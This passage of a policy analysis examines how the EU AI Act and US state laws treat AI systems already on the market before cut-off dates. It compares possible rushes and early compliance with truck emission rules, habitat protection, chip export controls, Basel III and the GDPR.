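AI developers change their products far more often than electricity companies rebuild boilers, so a vague test would cause more disputes. If every update ended an exemption, developers would have a reason to delay security fixes. If only large updates did, developers could split a large update into several small ones. By Shavell's reasoning, regulators should ask whether an update makes compliance cheaper or the model more dangerous. Retraining a model on new data would often make compliance cheaper, because the developer can keep proper records this time. Giving an old model access to customers' bank accounts could make it more dangerous, even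 if the model itself stays the same.

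## Which existing AI systems are exempt, and when does the exemption end?

Article 111 of the AI Act contains the open-ended exemption for existing high-risk systems and several temporary exemptions. The table is based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse reproduces, and its application dates for high-risk systems come from the Omnibus.

| Existing system | On the market or in use before | Must comply by |
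|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video (marking duty only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
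| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same cut-offs as other high-risk systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI components of large EU information systems, such as the Schengen database that police and border guards share | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* was partly out of date on these dates in August 2026. One answer gave the new application dates for high-risk systems, but another still gave the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. It also gave public authorities a deadline of 31 December 2030, so an agency that relied on it would comply five months late. The FAQ is right that the Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

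The high-risk exemption is very broad because it covers "operators", which includes the businesses that use a system as well as the company that made it. An employer with an exempt hiring tool therefore doesn't have to meet the Article 26 duty to tell applicants about it, although Shavell's theory gives no reason to exempt old tools from a duty that costs so little to meet.

### The "type and model" rule

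Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, if at least one unit of a high-risk AI system was lawfully on the market or in use before the cut-off, later units of the same "type and model" are also exempt. They need no extra certificate, as long as the design stays the same. Without this rule, a scanner that a hospital bought in 2029 would count as new even if the manufacturer had first sold an identical one in 2027, because EU product law normally looks at when each individual unit reached the market.

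The exemption can cover far more copies of a piece of software than existed at the cut-off. A company that sells a CV-screening tool to one employer in November 2027 can sell the same tool, still exempt, to thousands more in 2030. The American exemption for old power stations was narrower in this respect, because a new boiler built from old plans did not qualify.

The rule appears only in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override its articles, so a court could still read Article 111 more narrowly.

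### How postponement moved the cut-off

The original Article 111 set a fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The new version replaces that date with "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems, so postponing the chapter's duties also gives providers longer to qualify for the exemption. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows both versions.

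The wording is slightly imprecise because different parts of Chapter III apply on different dates. The provisions on notified bodies, for example, have applied since August 2025. Recital 39 refers to systems on the market before the "relevant provisions" apply, so the cutoff is most naturally read as the date when the main duties start for that kind of system.

On that reading, the cut-off moved by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by two years for regulated products, although the product duties moved by only one year. Under the original text, a product that first went on sale between August 2026 and August 2027 would have missed the exemption, even though its duties hadn't started yet.

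Suppose providers release new high-risk systems at a steady rate from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The original cut-off would have exempted 24 months of releases. The new one exempts 40 months of releases for sensitive uses (67% more) and 48 months for regulated products (twice as many).

Public authorities gained less, because their final deadline of August 2030 didn't move. They originally had four years to comply after the start of the high-risk duties for sensitive uses, and now have two years and eight months. The cut-off for the large EU information systems didn't move either. A component that goes into use in October 2027 misses that cut-off and seems to fall under the general rule for public authorities, so it would have to comply five months before an older component in the same database.

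### What counts as a significant change?

The European Commission's *Recital 177* page says a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", a term the Act defines for high-risk systems. A substantial modification is one that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

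This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems. They never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so their providers have no approved list of planned changes. It is also unclear how an update could affect compliance with requirements that never applied. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) finds a similar gap for general-purpose systems, which have no initial assessment to compare an update with. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

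One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification. The retailer made them, so it would take on the provider's duties. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

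- using the tool for every job the retailer advertises;
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications;
- changing the scoring weights in the settings that the vendor provides;
- replacing the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one.

Whether switching to a new underlying model counts as a significant change could decide how long many exemptions last. A vendor that rents access to a model has to switch when the model's developer retires it, which can happen within a year or two. If the switch counts as a significant change, the product's exemption may be short. If it doesn't, the product could stay exempt even though almost everything that determines its behaviour has changed. A vendor could also avoid having to switch by using a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw.

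The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on which changes end the exemption. CERRE wants them to exclude routine updates, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. That would suit CERRE's corporate members, but the concern is reasonable. Many routine updates can still add up to a new product, so regulators could compare each version with the one on sale at the cut-off rather than with the version before it.

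### Updated and fine-tuned models

A provider can change an older general-purpose model as much as it likes without losing the grace period. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, when it learns from a huge amount of data. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after that as development of the same model, and applies the grace period to the whole lifecycle.

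A provider could therefore take a model it released in July 2025, train it to use software tools, and release the much more capable result in 2026 under a new name. It would still have until August 2027 to comply. Only a new pre-training run would clearly create a new model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

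A stricter test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original:

modification compute > original training compute / 3

If training the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so to reach the threshold a company would have to train the model on about a third as much data as its developer did. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

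The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records will almost certainly stay below the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that the threshold never applies to the original provider, so the same training run could create a new model if a customer pays for it but only an update if the developer does.

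A company whose modification crosses the threshold today is releasing a new model after the cut-off, so the original model's grace period shouldn't protect it. The company's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must assess and reduce that risk.

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a downloadable model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third compute threshold is only indicative.

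Part of the exemption for older models will continue after August 2027. Their providers don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify these gaps. This is close to the policy that Shavell's theory implies. Providers of models still in training at the cut-off got no grace period, though the Commission invited them to explain when they would comply.

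### Models used only inside the company

The duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the market, but a developer may use a model internally for months before selling access. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps a developer choose which job applicants to reject would probably count, while one that only summarises staff meetings probably wouldn't.

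Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the same exception for purely internal use. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also limits the exception to models without systemic risk. This limit would bring most unreleased frontier models under the Act.

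Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model is placed on the market. A developer could argue that using an unreleased model to help build the next one counts as research and development.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier developers' internal use of a model usually counts as placing it on the market. Developers typically build the model into a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files. Under recital 97, a model is on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service, which can include the provider's own use. However, the Act's definition covers own use "in the Union", so the argument is weaker if a developer's staff use the model only in California.

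A broad reading of the market trigger would have the side effect of giving some models a grace period they wouldn't otherwise get. Suppose a developer started using a model internally in July 2025 and released it in October. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the model met the August cut-off and has a grace period until 2027. If it doesn't count, the developer had no duties while the model was internal, but had to comply as soon as it released the model.

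Developers also can't be sure whether previewing a model counts as placing it on the market. They often test new versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, or give selected customers early access. The Act has a regulated way to test high-risk systems in real conditions without placing them on the market, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems also cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system therefore has the same duties as a vendor, and gets the same exemption if it starts using the system before 2 December 2027.

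### How long do exempt systems stay in use?

Suppose an exempt model's share of use halves every four months. After t months, the fraction of its original share that remains is:

fraction remaining = 2^(−t/4)

After two years, the share has halved six times, to 1/64 (about 1.6%) of its original level. If total demand stays constant, the exempt use over those two years equals about 5.7 months of use at the original level. Just over half of it happens in the first four months. Ending the grace period after one year instead of two would therefore prevent only about 11% of the exempt use, while a later cut-off that exempted another popular model could add much more.

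The four-month figure is an assumption. If the share halved only once a year, a quarter would remain after two years. The Commission's broad definition of a model also slows turnover for legal purposes, because customers who switch to an updated version of an exempt model still count as using the exempt model.

Systems embedded in an organisation can stay in use much longer. A private hospital that installs software in July 2028 to warn staff when patients deteriorate may use it for ten years. If the level of use is constant, that is 120 months of exempt use, about 21 times as much as in the first example.

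A public agency's system has to comply by August 2030. Article 111 doesn't specify whether a state-run hospital counts as a public authority, so a vendor might have to bring a product into compliance for one hospital while another keeps the exempt version.

A hospital system can also become less reliable while its own design stays the same. In another of CERRE's examples, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on more recent patients. Its scores become more accurate for elderly people but no longer match the range on which the second system was tested, so the alarms may work less well. If the second system is exempt, it would probably stay exempt, because nobody has changed its design.

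### Existing models in California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act exempts frontier models released before a cut-off date. Most of their duties apply to the developer, so a large developer's safety framework and incident reports have to cover the models it released before the law took effect as well as new ones.

A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In California, a model already in use on 1 January 2026 needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. This exemption is much narrower than the EU's for high-risk systems, and the developer's continuing duties still apply.

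SB 53 also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if they haven't released those models.

Constant updates cause the same difficulty in California as in the EU, because SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a substantial modification. But a mistake has smaller consequences in California. A developer there that wrongly treats an update as minor will miss a transparency report, while a provider that makes the same mistake with an exempt hiring system in the EU could miss every high-risk duty in the AI Act.

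## Do firms rush to act before a rule applies?

Firms sometimes rush to act before a costly rule applies. They are likely to do this when costs will jump on a known date, they can act earlier, and the rule won't cover what they do before that date. American haulage companies faced these conditions before new pollution standards for truck engines took effect in 2007, and they probably bought tens of thousands of trucks early. The evidence of early buying before other truck standards is much weaker.

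### Why a truck buyer would hurry

*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) models how haulage companies act when they know that new trucks will soon cost more. In the model, a company buys a truck if it expects the truck to earn more than it costs, and scraps one that costs more to run than it brings in. After the price rise, companies will buy fewer trucks, so freight rates will go up. A company that buys just before the price rise will earn those higher rates with a cheaper truck. Companies therefore keep buying early until the extra trucks lower current freight rates enough to cancel that advantage.

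In this model, a bigger price rise causes a bigger rush. Most of the early buying happens just before the deadline, because a truck bought a year ahead spends more of its life earning the old rates. After the deadline, sales fall by the number of trucks bought early, since companies have only changed when they buy.

The model also predicts no rush if a rule pays for itself. Greenhouse gas standards make trucks more expensive but reduce fuel bills, whereas soot filters save the owner nothing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected the savings from one set of greenhouse gas standards to cover the extra cost within several years.

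### The 2007 truck standards

The EPA finalised the 2007 standards in 2001, so everyone had about six years' notice. The standards cut the limits on soot and nitrogen oxides by about 90%. The EPA expected them to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while manufacturers and analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Many haulage companies also worried that the new equipment, which they had never used, would break down.

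Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how sales normally vary with national income, oil prices and the season, then looked for months that didn't fit. Sales averaged 14,400 trucks a month. In the seven months before July 2007, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected, and in the seven months after, they bought about 5,200 fewer. In total, they bought roughly 31,000 extra trucks before the deadline and 37,000 fewer after it, and the difference between the two totals isn't statistically significant.

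The study's dates for the spike are less convincing. Most other researchers count the standards from January 2007, when the model year began. Dealers sold 87,300 Class 8 trucks in the first half of 2007, or about 14,550 a month, which is almost exactly the long-run average. Those months probably look like a spike because the study gives each year its own baseline, and weak sales in the second half lowered the baseline for 2007. The same method also pushes the results towards a spike and slump of equal size.

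Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*, found that the boom came earlier. They compared heavy and medium trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standards didn't cover. In the second half of 2006, sales of heavy and medium trucks were 38% higher than expected and production was 65% higher. But they found no significant fall in the first half of 2007. They concluded that something other than the standards had probably caused the boom, because a fall should follow early buying.

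Three environmental groups that support strict standards commissioned this report, and its own results for Class 8 trucks look more like a rush. Sales were 45% above the expected level in 2006 and 23% below it in 2007. Most of the fall came in the second half of 2007, and Freeman and colleagues suggest that the approaching recession caused it, since truck sales usually drop before a recession. That may explain part of the fall. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports that dealers had stocked up on trucks with 2006 engines. Each of these counted as a sale only when a customer took it, which is a simpler explanation for the late start of the slump.

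Estimates of the number of trucks vary widely. Industry groups cite a figure from NERA, an economic consultancy. Calpin and Plaza-Jennings (2012) repeat it in *A Look Back at EPA's Cost and Other Impact Projections*, written on behalf of American truck dealers. Freeman and colleagues attribute different numbers to the same NERA study. They also list estimates by ACT Research, which forecasts truck sales, and by consultants working for the EPA.

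| Estimate | Extra trucks before | Period | Fewer trucks after | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERA, according to Calpin and Plaza-Jennings | 104,077 | 2 years | 149,272 | 2 years |
| NERA, according to Freeman and colleagues | 119,072 | 2 years | 182,749 | 2 years |
| ACT Research, including medium trucks | 147,000 | 21 months | Not estimated | – |
| Analysts in early 2007, according to Smith and Lockridge | 55,000 | Not given | – | – |
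| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 31,000 | 7 months | 37,000 | 7 months |
| Consultants for the EPA | None found | – | 15,400 | 6 months |

NERA's estimate is probably too high. NERA compared actual sales with a baseline that grew by 2% a year from 1995, so it counted any extra sales caused by a strong economy as early buying. The slump it measured also includes 2008, when the economy was in recession.

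Researchers disagree even more about an earlier deadline. Most engine makers had agreed in a legal settlement to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, found that American and Canadian truck production was 20% to 23% higher in the six months before that date. Freeman and colleagues found that American production and sales were both below the expected level in those same months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no shock in 1998, 2002 or 2010 as strong as the one in 2007. They suggest this is because the 2007 standards cost the most and required technology that truckers didn't know.

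### Did the rush do lasting harm?

Freeman and colleagues found no significant change in manufacturing jobs before or after the 2007 standards, although production had risen sharply. Hiring and training people for a short boom is expensive, so manufacturers may have avoided it. Calpin and Plaza-Jennings blame the standards for layoffs at several companies, including nearly 1,800 at Freightliner in 2007. Both accounts could be right, since a plant can lose many workers without much effect on the industry's total.

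Early buying has two opposite effects on pollution. The trucks companies buy early are dirtier than the ones they would have bought later, and stay dirtier for as long as they run. But the extra trucks lower freight rates, which pushes some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins couldn't determine from theory which effect is larger, and they didn't estimate the size of either one.

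A rough way to judge the cost is to treat the rush as a delay to the rule:

equivalent delay = trucks bought early / normal monthly sales

If companies bought 31,000 trucks early, the effect on the fleet was about the same as starting the standards two months later. With NERA's figure of 104,000 trucks, the equivalent delay was about seven months. Both delays are short compared with the six years of notice the EPA gave, and neither calculation includes the benefit of scrapping old trucks sooner.

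*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares the EPA's assumptions about the 2007 standards with what had happened by 2022, and finds that early sales made very little difference to emissions that year. The EPA's largest mistake was to expect owners to scrap old trucks sooner than they did. According to the journal version, this mistake alone led the EPA to understate the reduction in emissions by 0.52 million tons. The result for 2022 can't show how much extra pollution the early trucks caused in previous years, when they were newer and probably drove further.

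### A rush that ran out of trucks

Another set of truck standards starts with model year 2027, and companies have again bought trucks early, this time with much less certainty about the requirements they were avoiding. The EPA planned "major changes" to the requirements while keeping the start date, according to Truck Parts and Service's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*.

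Early truck buying reached its limit in the summer of 2026 because factories had sold their remaining production slots for the year (Fisher, *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*, 2026). By early November, companies were putting off orders because they didn't know what a 2027 truck would cost (Heavy Duty Trucking, *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders*, 2026). So uncertainty about a rule can reduce buying as well as bring it forward.

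Orders then rose to a record 57,100 in November. Guthrie (2026), in *ACT*, attributes the rise to demand for replacements, and De Lombaerde (2026), in *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*, points to strong freight rates and pent-up demand. The buyers are unlikely to have been trying to avoid the standards, because factories had no slots left in 2026 and will probably build most of these trucks after the standards start.

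### When the damage can't be undone

In North Carolina, some landowners cut down pine trees to avoid rules protecting the red-cockaded woodpecker. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage an endangered animal's habitat, even on private land, but only if the animal lives there. These woodpeckers usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner who cuts the trees before any birds arrive can legally keep both the birds and the restrictions away. The old forest can then take 70 years to replace.

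Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony of woodpeckers. Protecting 200 acres of mature pine could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) uses surveys of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 and 1990 to compare plots near many woodpeckers with similar plots near few or none. The chance that an owner cut a 50-year-old stand between the surveys was 44.1% if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and 50.9% if there were 171 colonies nearby.

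Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also harvested their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, rather than everyone harvesting slightly earlier. For example, the landowner Ben Cone lowered his usual harvest age from 80 years to 40.

In total, Lueck and Michael estimate that owners felled between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres. That land could have supported 25 to 76 colonies, compared with the 371 in the state's main woodpecker region in 1990. The lowest estimate counts only colonies within five miles, and the effect at that distance wasn't statistically significant. They also couldn't tell whether the Act helped or harmed the woodpecker overall, because it stopped other owners from felling trees where birds already lived.

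Owners later seem to have stopped doing this. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995, owners who agreed to protect their existing birds could avoid further restrictions if more arrived. Both changes gave owners less reason to cut, although the studies don't prove that they caused the change in behavior.

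The woodpecker rule had no application date, since each owner's restrictions depended on where the birds went. But landowners have also reacted to announcements. In 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that owners developed land about a year sooner around the time the government published a map of protected habitat.

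In theory, a rush to act before a rule applies can do more harm than having no rule at all. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* shows how this could happen if firms expect the government to give out free permits based on past use, because they would pollute or extract more to qualify. The wetland owners had a simpler reason to hurry, but their case is worrying for the same reason, since they were warned before the protection took effect and could finish the damage in between.

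### AI chips before export controls

Buyers of AI chips in China have had the same reasons to hurry as truck buyers had. American export controls can stop sales altogether, a company with enough cash can order early, and a chip that has already arrived can stay in use.

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of chips from Nvidia, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 chips to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. On 17 October the US government announced controls that covered the A800, to take effect about a month later. Six days after the announcement, it told Nvidia that the restrictions applied immediately. The orders for 2024 had probably come too late, because they were of no use if Nvidia couldn't ship the chips.

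A larger wave of orders in 2025 is harder to interpret. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of the year, and in April the US government began to require a licence for them. Fear of controls was one likely reason for the orders, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had also just released popular new models, and businesses needed chips to run them. The size of the orders doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

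The formula for trucks also gives a rough estimate of how long a stockpile delays a control's effect. A company that receives a year's supply of chips before the control starts delays most of the effect by about a year. The delay is shorter if the company's needs are growing, and the stockpile becomes less useful as competitors elsewhere buy better chips.

### AI releases around the EU's cut-off dates

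The AI Act's grace period gave developers a reason to release new general-purpose models before 2 August 2025. Several releases came within a week of that date:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August.
- OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, on 5 August.
- OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

These dates are very weak evidence of motive. Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5, and Opus 4.1 was an update to a model from May. Updates share the original model's grace period, so neither Google's release the day before the cut-off nor Anthropic's release after it changed how long the company had to comply.

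GPT-5 is a less clear case because its status depends on whether OpenAI built it on a new pre-training run. If so, OpenAI gave up two extra years to comply, which it could have had by releasing GPT-5 six days earlier. It appears to have given up the same extension for gpt-oss, though the Act requires less documentation for openly licensed models, so OpenAI had less to avoid. Either OpenAI didn't value the extra time much or the models weren't ready.

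Counting releases wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year at random times. The chance of three or more in any particular month is about 5%, but the chance of this happening in at least one month of the year is nearly half. Researchers studying trucks have thousands of sales a month to work with, while those studying frontier models would have only a handful of releases. A launch plan or internal message that mentioned the cut-off would be much better evidence than release dates.

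The cut-off of 2 August 2026 gave developers less reason to hurry. Generative systems released before that date got only four more months to start marking their output. The much more valuable high-risk exemption originally had the same cut-off, but the EU postponed it before that date arrived. If vendors rush to qualify for that exemption, the rush should be visible in late 2027, before the new cut-off for uses such as hiring.

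### Is releasing a model like buying a truck?

A company that wants ten trucks with old engines has to buy all ten before the deadline. An AI vendor that wants the EU's high-risk exemption may need to sell only one copy by then, because later copies of the same design are exempt too. A rush could therefore involve very few sales, and sales need not slump afterwards, because the vendor hasn't used up any future demand. The methods researchers used for trucks would probably not detect such a rush. Regulators would learn more by looking for products launched with one or two customers just before the deadline.

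Frontier developers also have less room to bring a release forward. Competition already gives them a strong reason to release a model as soon as they can, and a grace period adds only a little. Hurrying would mean cutting back on training or testing. Truck companies that bought early got an engine they already knew and trusted, whereas customers of a hurried model would get a less tested product.

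How long the harm from a rushed release lasts depends on who controls the model. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can fix problems later, and most customers will move to a newer model fairly soon. Such a release is like a truck bought before a new rule applies, but it stays in use for a much shorter time.

A downloadable model is closer to the felled pines, because the developer can't recall the copies. The release date matters only if the rule would have changed what the developer released. A summary of training data is nearly as useful if it comes out a year late. But if the rule would have required a test that led the developer to add safeguards or keep the model private, releasing the model a day before the cut-off could do permanent harm. The EU's grace period for older general-purpose models covers both paperwork and safety duties.

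## Do firms comply early, and does postponement change that?

Some firms comply years before a rule applies, especially when investors or customers can see whether they have. Large banks did this after regulators agreed on stricter capital rules in 2010. But many businesses did little about the EU's data protection law until the last few weeks of its two-year lead time. Frontier AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, but few of the developers can have been reacting to a particular law. In theory, postponing a rule makes early compliance less attractive, and a senior EU official said even talk of postponing the AI Act had this effect.

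### Why a firm might not wait

A company may spend several years developing a medical scanner and then sell it for ten years. If it starts a new design in 2026, it can keep records during development that the AI Act will require from 2028, instead of reconstructing them later.

Complying early still costs a company the returns it could have earned on the money. If compliance costs €500,000 and the company normally earns 8% a year on its investments, spending the money two years early costs it about €83,000 in lost earnings. Complying early is therefore worthwhile if it avoids more than €83,000 of later rework.

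Customers and investors can also push a firm to act early. A hospital that expects to use a scanner until 2036 has good reason to ask whether it will meet the rules that apply in 2028, and investors may worry about a large compliance bill that the firm hasn't disclosed. But this pressure works only if outsiders can check what the firm tells them.

Some firms want to influence the rule itself. A company with a working procedure can show legislators that it's practical. If they write that procedure into law, only the company's competitors have to change.

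### Banks and Basel III

Basel III is an agreement that banking regulators from the major economies reached in 2010, after the financial crisis. It raised the minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = common equity / risk-weighted assets

Common equity is roughly the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more. Regulators required common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%, so banks needed 7% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. They phased in the minimum from 2013 to 2015 and the buffer from 2016 to January 2019.

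The Basel Committee, which wrote the rules, regularly collected data from about 100 large international banks. It calculated what their ratios would have been if the final rules had already applied.

| Date | Average ratio under the final rules | Basel III minimum at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 5.7% | Not yet agreed |
| June 2011 | 7.1% | Not yet in force |
| June 2012 | 8.5% | Not yet in force |
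| June 2013 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| June 2014 | 10.8% | 4% |

The average bank reached the 7% level seven and a half years early. Weaker banks took a little longer. At the end of 2009, the banks below 7% would have needed another €577 billion of equity between them to reach that level, but by June 2014 they needed less than €4 billion.

Banks complied early partly because of pressure from investors and supervisors. Analysts compared banks on their "fully loaded" ratios, which ignored the phase-in, so a bank that used all the time it was allowed looked weak beside its rivals. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large European banks to reach a 9% ratio, on a looser definition of capital, by the middle of 2012. American regulators used stress tests to restrict dividends. Banks would probably have raised some capital after the crisis anyway, so the figures overstate Basel III's effect.

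Banks also had a practical reason to start early. Cohen and Scatigna (2014), in *Banks and capital requirements*, studied 94 large banks and found that most of the increase in their capital ratios came from retained earnings, the profits a bank keeps instead of paying out. These profits accumulate over years, so a bank that relies on them can't wait until the last few months before a deadline.

### Businesses and the GDPR

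The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entered into force in May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. When the British government surveyed businesses in late 2017, only 38% had heard of the GDPR, and 27% of those had made changes because of it. So about one business in ten had started preparing, with roughly half a year left. Large firms were more likely to know about the law, and many of the others were small businesses that held little personal data.

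Websites are easier to study because researchers can see them change. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the 28 countries then in the EU. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to May 2018, when the law began to apply. After that date, 62.1% of sites showed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points from January.

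In *Privacy and market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites worked with. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, websites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the total had recovered, although advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely, were still affected. Many websites seem to have made a cautious change at the deadline and reversed it when they saw little enforcement.

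Some businesses left the market instead. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimated that GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to exit.

Waiting to comply with the GDPR was sometimes reasonable. A website can remove an advertising tracker in an afternoon, so doing it a year early would only have cost it revenue. Finding every copy of a customer's data takes much longer, but outsiders can't see whether a company has done it. GDPR compliance had no number like a bank's capital ratio, which investors could read in the bank's accounts.

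AI compliance mostly resembles GDPR compliance in that customers can't easily check it. For example, they can't easily tell whether the data behind a hiring tool meets the AI Act's quality criteria. Publishing a safety framework is an exception, because anyone can see whether a developer has done it.

### AI developers before the deadlines

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's SB 53 didn't require such frameworks until January 2026, so by dates alone, the developers complied up to 27 months early.

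But Anthropic and OpenAI published before California legislators introduced SB 1047, the earlier safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. They may have expected some regulation and hoped to shape it, but they can't have been preparing for SB 53, which largely made an existing practice mandatory.

Many other companies published frameworks because they had promised to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies told governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that February, within days of the summit, so even a voluntary deadline seems to have produced a last-minute rush.

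Work that only the new law explains is a better sign of anticipation. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law applied. It must have started work on the framework earlier, but it published on time rather than early. SB 53 probably makes more difference after publication, because a large developer that materially changes its framework now has to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Under a voluntary policy, it could have weakened the framework without explanation.

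Signatures to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are also weaker evidence of early compliance than they look. The Commission listed 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties applied and a year before it could issue fines. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

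The companies had to comply from the following day whether they signed or not, so signing early was a choice about how to comply. The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google was among the companies that had asked for a grace period to comply with the code, and it got something fairly similar by signing.

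There is much less evidence of early work on the AI Act's high-risk duties. *From Obligation to Specification* (July 2026) surveyed 15 people about how their organisations were preparing for the Act. 40% were experimenting with implementation or adapting their processes, and 27% were monitoring developments. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements. Almost half the respondents spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR.

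The survey's fifteen respondents are too few to represent European industry, and people who agree to answer 58 questions about the AI Act probably care about it more than most. If so, the typical firm may have been even less ready. The survey also can't show how many firms would have been ready if nobody had proposed a delay.

### From "stop the clock" to the Omnibus

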